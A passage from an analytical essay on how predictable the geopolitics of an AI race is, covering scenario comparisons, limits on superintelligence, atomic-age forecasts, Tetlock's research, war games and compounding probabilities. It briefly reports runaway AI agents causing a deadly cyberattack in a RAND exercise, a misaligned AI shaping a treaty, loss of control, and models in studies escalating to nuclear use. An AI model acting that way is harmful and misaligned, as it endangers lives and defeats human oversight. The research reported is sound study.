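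| Amodei and Aschenbrenner: democratic coalition | Yes, in Aschenbrenner's version | Long | Accept a deal | Shares the benefits | Yes |
| Forethought: binding commitments | Possibly | Long | Bargain early | Binds itself | Only in part, by choice |
| Drexler, MacAskill and Moorhouse: abundance | Not specified | Not specified | Have less reason to fight | Shares the wealth | Assumed |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown ending | Never tested | Just long enough | China's AI makes a deal | Shares the benefits | Yes, but only a small committee |

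The two views in some of these pairs are incompatible. Fearon deliberately includes superintelligence in his argument that deterrence will survive, so he and Amadori and co-authors disagree about the same technology. Better evidence about submarines, decoys and missile defence could show which view is closer to the truth. Aschenbrenner's plan also contradicts Rendall and colleagues' warning, because the plan depends on China waiting while it loses and on the United States controlling an AI that it built in a hurry.

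Kreps and Brundage disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want governments to know more about one another's AI, but they differ on whether a fast race would provide that knowledge. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from their timetables.

Other scenarios could happen together. A holder could dominate the world and still make everyone richer, as in Forethought's account of middle powers whose citizens are wealthy and free but whose governments matter much less. Terrorists could release a pathogen while the superpowers' nuclear deterrents remained intact. For months or years, the treaty that AI helps to write in the optimistic scenario could look just like the one in *AI 2027*'s race ending. The difference would be whether the AI was misaligned, which the governments signing might be unable to check independently.

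## Judging how far the outcome can be predicted

How much anyone can foresee partly determines which of these scenarios a government should prepare for. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and co-authors argue that fast AI progress makes geopolitics easier to forecast than usual, because a single factor, access to the best AI, decides the outcome. If AI research lets the leading state keep pulling ahead, an analyst could largely ignore the alliances, geography and leadership that complicate forecasts of ordinary wars. If progress stalls before AI automates research, they expect the future to be harder to predict.

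Rendall and colleagues think the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how societies will respond, and each affects the other. They compare people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### Whether one factor decides the outcome

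The gorilla comparison gives more reason to doubt predictions of how a side would win than predictions of which side would win. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can be almost sure of losing. Likewise, a gorilla with some grasp of human intelligence might have expected humans to win, even if it couldn't have imagined rifles. In this respect the comparison supports Amadori and co-authors. It fits a race between states less well because the rival would have AI too, and a rival three months behind is more like a slightly weaker chess player than a gorilla.

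The single-factor argument can at best rule out some endings. Access to the best AI doesn't determine which of the three endings that Amadori and co-authors expect (domination, war or loss of control) would follow. Whether the trailing state attacks depends on what it notices and how much it fears retaliation, and whether developers keep control depends on their skill and caution.

Even the winner might be hard to predict. When a lead compounds, a small difference at the start can decide the result, and small differences are hard to measure. Suppose analysts estimate that the holder is three months ahead, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. There is then a 16 percent chance that the rival is ahead. If the standard deviation is six months, the chance is 31 percent. This mistake would hardly matter in a slow competition, but if leads compound quickly,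 the analysts would have picked the wrong winner. Fast progress could therefore make the result both more lopsided and harder to predict. Predicting the winner from its lead works best where the gap is already obvious, as it is between the United States and a country with almost no AI industry.

Predicting which state would win also leaves open what it would do afterward. Amadori and co-authors themselves warn that there would be "no guarantee" that the victor would respect other countries' sovereignty. In 1946 everyone knew that only the United States had the atomic bomb, but they could not tell from that alone whether it would attack the Soviet Union.

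Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure which state will win and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this state would then leave others alone. The chance that it wins and leaves them alone is 45 percent. Certainty about the winner would raise that only to 50 percent. If evidence about the state's leaders and institutions instead raised the chance of it leaving others alone from 50 to 80 percent, the combined chance would rise to 72 percent. Analysts might therefore learn more from studying who would control the AI than from another comparison of models.

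### Limits on what AI could do

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon objects to arguments that answer every objection by giving the AI another power. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Suppose AI makes missile defence perfect. A rival could still smuggle nuclear weapons into the holder's cities, but someone could reply that the AI might be so good at spotting patterns that it would catch every smuggler. Fearon expresses disbelief at this last step but doesn't argue against it.

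He complains that this kind of debate cannot guide policy. If AI might do anything physics allows, he argues, no defence is worth building, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. He therefore suggests some limits, though he admits they are loose. He cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, for limits set by physics and computation.

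Computational limits matter when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Checking every possible way of sorting 300 objects into warheads and decoys would mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no conceivable computer could do it. But if a good sensor could identify each object separately, 300 readings would be enough. The limit therefore protects a rival only if its decoys force the attacker to classify all the objects together instead of one at a time.

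Missing information is a firmer obstacle. In 1979 the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. A Soviet attacker that didn't know which shelters held missiles would have had to attack them all, however good its computers were. A well-placed spy could have removed that need by finding out where the missiles were. The limit applies to reasoning from existing data, but a powerful AI might help its owner collect more.

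Randomness protects a defender in a similar way. If a commander picks one of four routes by rolling a die in private, an AI that knows everything about the commander's habits will guess right only a quarter of the time. Weisiger argues that armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals might have encircled the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but it could still fail. However, unpredictability helps little against an enemy that is strong enough to guard all four routes, or that can see which route the commander takes and react in time.

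Fearon also doubts that AI could predict years ahead whether a particular war will happen, since too many small, invisible events affect the outcome. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on LessWrong, bases a similar argument on chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they make any forecast useless. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by only twenty. Even single neurons can behave chaotically, which might make some human decisions unpredictable in principle.

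But people often succeed without accurate long-range forecasts. A commenter on the essay noted that human brains got people to the moon, whether or not those brains are chaotic. A pilot doesn't need to predict every gust of wind, because small corrections keep the aircraft on course. An AI that could watch events and intervene would need much less foresight than one that had to plan everything beforehand. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a disarming strike, which allows few corrections once it starts, but a much weaker one to years of economic pressure or political manipulation.

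Fearon's last limit is that turning a design into a working weapon takes thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict, and no AI could remove all such conflicts. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Of Fearon's limits, this one probably protects a rival least, because a government that replaced its staff with obedient AI would have fewer people to persuade.

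Fearon's approach works well against claims that AI is certain to find every submarine or foresee every move, but it cannot show how likely an imperfect attack is to succeed. A gorilla could have correctly listed things that humans cannot do, such as beat a gorilla at wrestling, and still have been in danger from humans.

### What people predicted in the 1940s

The early atomic age offers a rough check on predictions about a new and decisive weapon. George Orwell published his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945. The strategist Bernard Brodie edited and partly wrote *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Bertrand Russell described the choices facing the West in a talk at Westminster School in November 1948.

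| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Orwell | Two or three super-states would divide the world, avoid using the bomb on each other and remain in a permanent "cold war" | Two superpowers did much of this for four decades, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 |
| Brodie | No adequate defence would exist, others would be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the main purpose of armed forces would be to prevent war | Deterrence became central to strategy and the Soviet Union had a growing stockpile by the early 1950s, but both superpowers also fought wars against weaker opponents |
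| Russell | If Soviet policy did not change, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission | None of the three |

Orwell reasoned from the atomic bomb's price. He thought cheap weapons such as rifles helped rebels and small nations, while a weapon that only a few countries could afford would make the strong stronger. From this he accurately predicted the superpowers' standoff. He also expected subject peoples to have little hope of revolt, but most European colonies became independent within thirty years. Much poorer countries such as Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs of their own.

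Brodie started from the bomb's destructive power. If a few bombs could ruin a city and no defence could stop them all, outnumbering the enemy in bombs would matter much less than outnumbering it in tanks. This reasoning has held up well. But the absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that deterrence was reliable, since the world may also have been lucky.

Russell's list left out a long, hostile peace, although Orwell had described one three years earlier. Anyone who says that an AI race can end in only a few ways risks leaving out a possible outcome too.

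Dates were especially hard to predict. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build an atomic bomb. A CIA memorandum of September 20, 1949, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had already tested one on August 29.

A success rate can't be calculated from these examples, because people remember Orwell and Brodie partly for being right. Many confident predictions from the period failed. In 1960, for example, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. Still, it seems significant that the best predictions came from physical facts about the weapon, such as its cost and the difficulty of stopping it, while predictions about dates and leaders' choices did worse. If the same holds for AI, forecasts about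 the price of interceptors deserve more confidence than forecasts about what the holder will demand.

### How well experts forecast politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of selective memory by collecting predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on political and economic trends. Over about two decades they gave 82,361 probability estimates, mostly by dividing 100 percent among three possible outcomes. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened, and about 27 percent of those they called certain did not.

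Tetlock found that experts who explained events with one big idea made less accurate forecasts than those who combined many, particularly over the long range. This is a reason to be wary of the single-factor argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Tetlock's questions were mostly about ordinary politics, where many causes matter, while Amadori and co-authors claim that one cause would dominate only in an unusual future.

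Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, consistently forecast better than others. But most of the questions had answers within a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy in his earlier study had declined toward chance five years out.

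Skill at forecasting politics may also not carry over to AI. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped organise, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting what follows a superweapon requires good judgment about both politics and technology, often over several years.

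Suppose advisers told a president that retaliation was impossible. If they were wrong as often as Tetlock's experts, the chance of retaliation would be 15 percent. Weapons engineers with good test data might do much better, but political advisers guessing at an enemy's secret plans might not. In either case, the advisers' past record would be a better guide to their accuracy than how confident they sounded.

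### What war games add

War games let researchers watch people make choices in situations that have never occurred. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the US president. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had reached AGI, and it asked the government for help.

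The players' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise couldn't show which group was right about AGI, but it suggests that a forecast of American policy needs to consider who would be giving the advice.

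Another *Infinite Potential* report, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a different two-hour exercise. Players had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. Players wanted to prepare for a possible conflict near Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to shut down networks if the attacker was a runaway AI. They saw these responses as incompatible, so misidentifying the culprit could have been disastrous. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

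The longest series of games is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Usually, four teams take the roles of two governments and two technology companies. They choose policies and research projects in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. Spying and cyberattacks were common. Several teams often reached very advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

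These results partly contradict the idea of a lone victor, but the evidence is weak. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Some results also follow from the rules. For example, companies usually outpaced governments, but the designers had built the game to produce that result unless governments acted early.

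### AI models as players

Researchers can run many more games if AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

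Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini mentioned GPT-5.2's habit of restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply. Random accidents built into the game then turned both moves into all-out nuclear war. These games are a warning against predicting that a holder or rival will be cautious because it always has been. But Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

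*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with multiple-choice questions instead of full games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

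All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer all five times on only 44 percent of prompts. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times on 84 percent of prompts, and the real figure was 67 percent. The models were therefore probably very consistent on some questions and much less so on others. A single run can be quite misleading about what even the same model would do next time.

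### Why games do not give probabilities

How often an outcome occurs in a game depends on its designers' choices. GPT-5.2 won half its 12 games against other models because eight of them had deadlines. If only three had, and its win rates with and without deadlines had stayed the same, it would have won about 19 percent overall. Nobody knows what share of real crises over a superweapon would have a deadline, so neither figure predicts how such a player would fare in one.

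Small samples add to the problem. If only 47 percent of groups favoured a response, all four groups in an exercise would still choose it about one time in 20. Repeating the exercise would reduce this kind of error, and Smith and colleagues plan to draw policy conclusions only once they have enough runs. But repetition cannot correct an unrealistic scenario. The 380,000 answers that Jensen and colleagues collected measure how certain models respond to 151 situations, and they are much weaker evidence about presidents or about other situations.

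Games are better at finding possibilities that analysts have missed. If players keep asking who launched an attack, for instance, a government can work on ways to identify attackers before a crisis. A game simulating the late 1940s might have suggested to Russell that the two sides could simply go on threatening each other for decades.

### Multiplying the steps of a story

A forecast that the holder will dominate has four main steps, which concern the weapon, the lead, the rivals and the holder's choice. If each step has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the forecast is probably wrong even though each step is likely.

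Small errors in the estimate for each step change the result a lot. If each of the four steps has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen is 13 percent, and at 80 percent each it is 41 percent. Few people could honestly claim to know these chances to within ten points.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since fast AI progress could affect all of them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each step has a 90 percent chance if progress is fast but only 50 percent if it is slow. Each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all four happen is now (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2, or 36 percent.

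A shared cause can also make some steps more likely and others less likely. Fast progress might strengthen the weapon and lengthen the holder's lead, but it might also alarm rivals into attacking and make the holder feel safe enough to demand little. Each step has an overall chance of 70 percent in every row of this table.

| How the steps are related | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|
| Independent | 24% |
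| Fast progress makes all four more likely | 36% |
| Fast progress makes two more likely and two less likely | 20% |
| All four happen together or not at all | 70% |

If four steps each have a 70 percent chance, the chance that all four happen could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percent. To narrow this down, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. If fast progress makes all four steps more likely, for example, those estimates might be 70, 76, 81 and 84 percent, rising because each success is further evidence that progress is fast.

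*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used this method to estimate the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including technical advances such as cheap, capable robots and avoiding interruptions such as wars and pandemics. The result was 0.4 percent, equivalent to about 58 percent per step. At 75 percent per step, it would have been about 6 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, but it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to raise the tenth estimate enough. AI's rapid progress since 2023 suggests that at least their technical estimates were too low.

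Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also mislead, because an outcome may be fairly likely even when one particular route to it is improbable. A state with the superweapon might come to dominate through economic growth, a cyberattack or a rival's collapse, without disarming anyone. If three other independent routes each had a 10 percent chance, the total chance of domination would rise from 24 to about 45 percent.

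In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) advise Washington not to plan for a single future. They describe eight possible worlds, based on three yes-or-no questions: whether AI advances to superintelligence, whether its breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If the more likely answer to each question had a 70 percent chance, independent of the others, the most likely world would have only a 34 percent chance. A plan that worked only in that world would probably fail. Policies that help in several worlds, such as the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, are safer, but a government that spreads its money across all eight will be less prepared for whichever one arrives.
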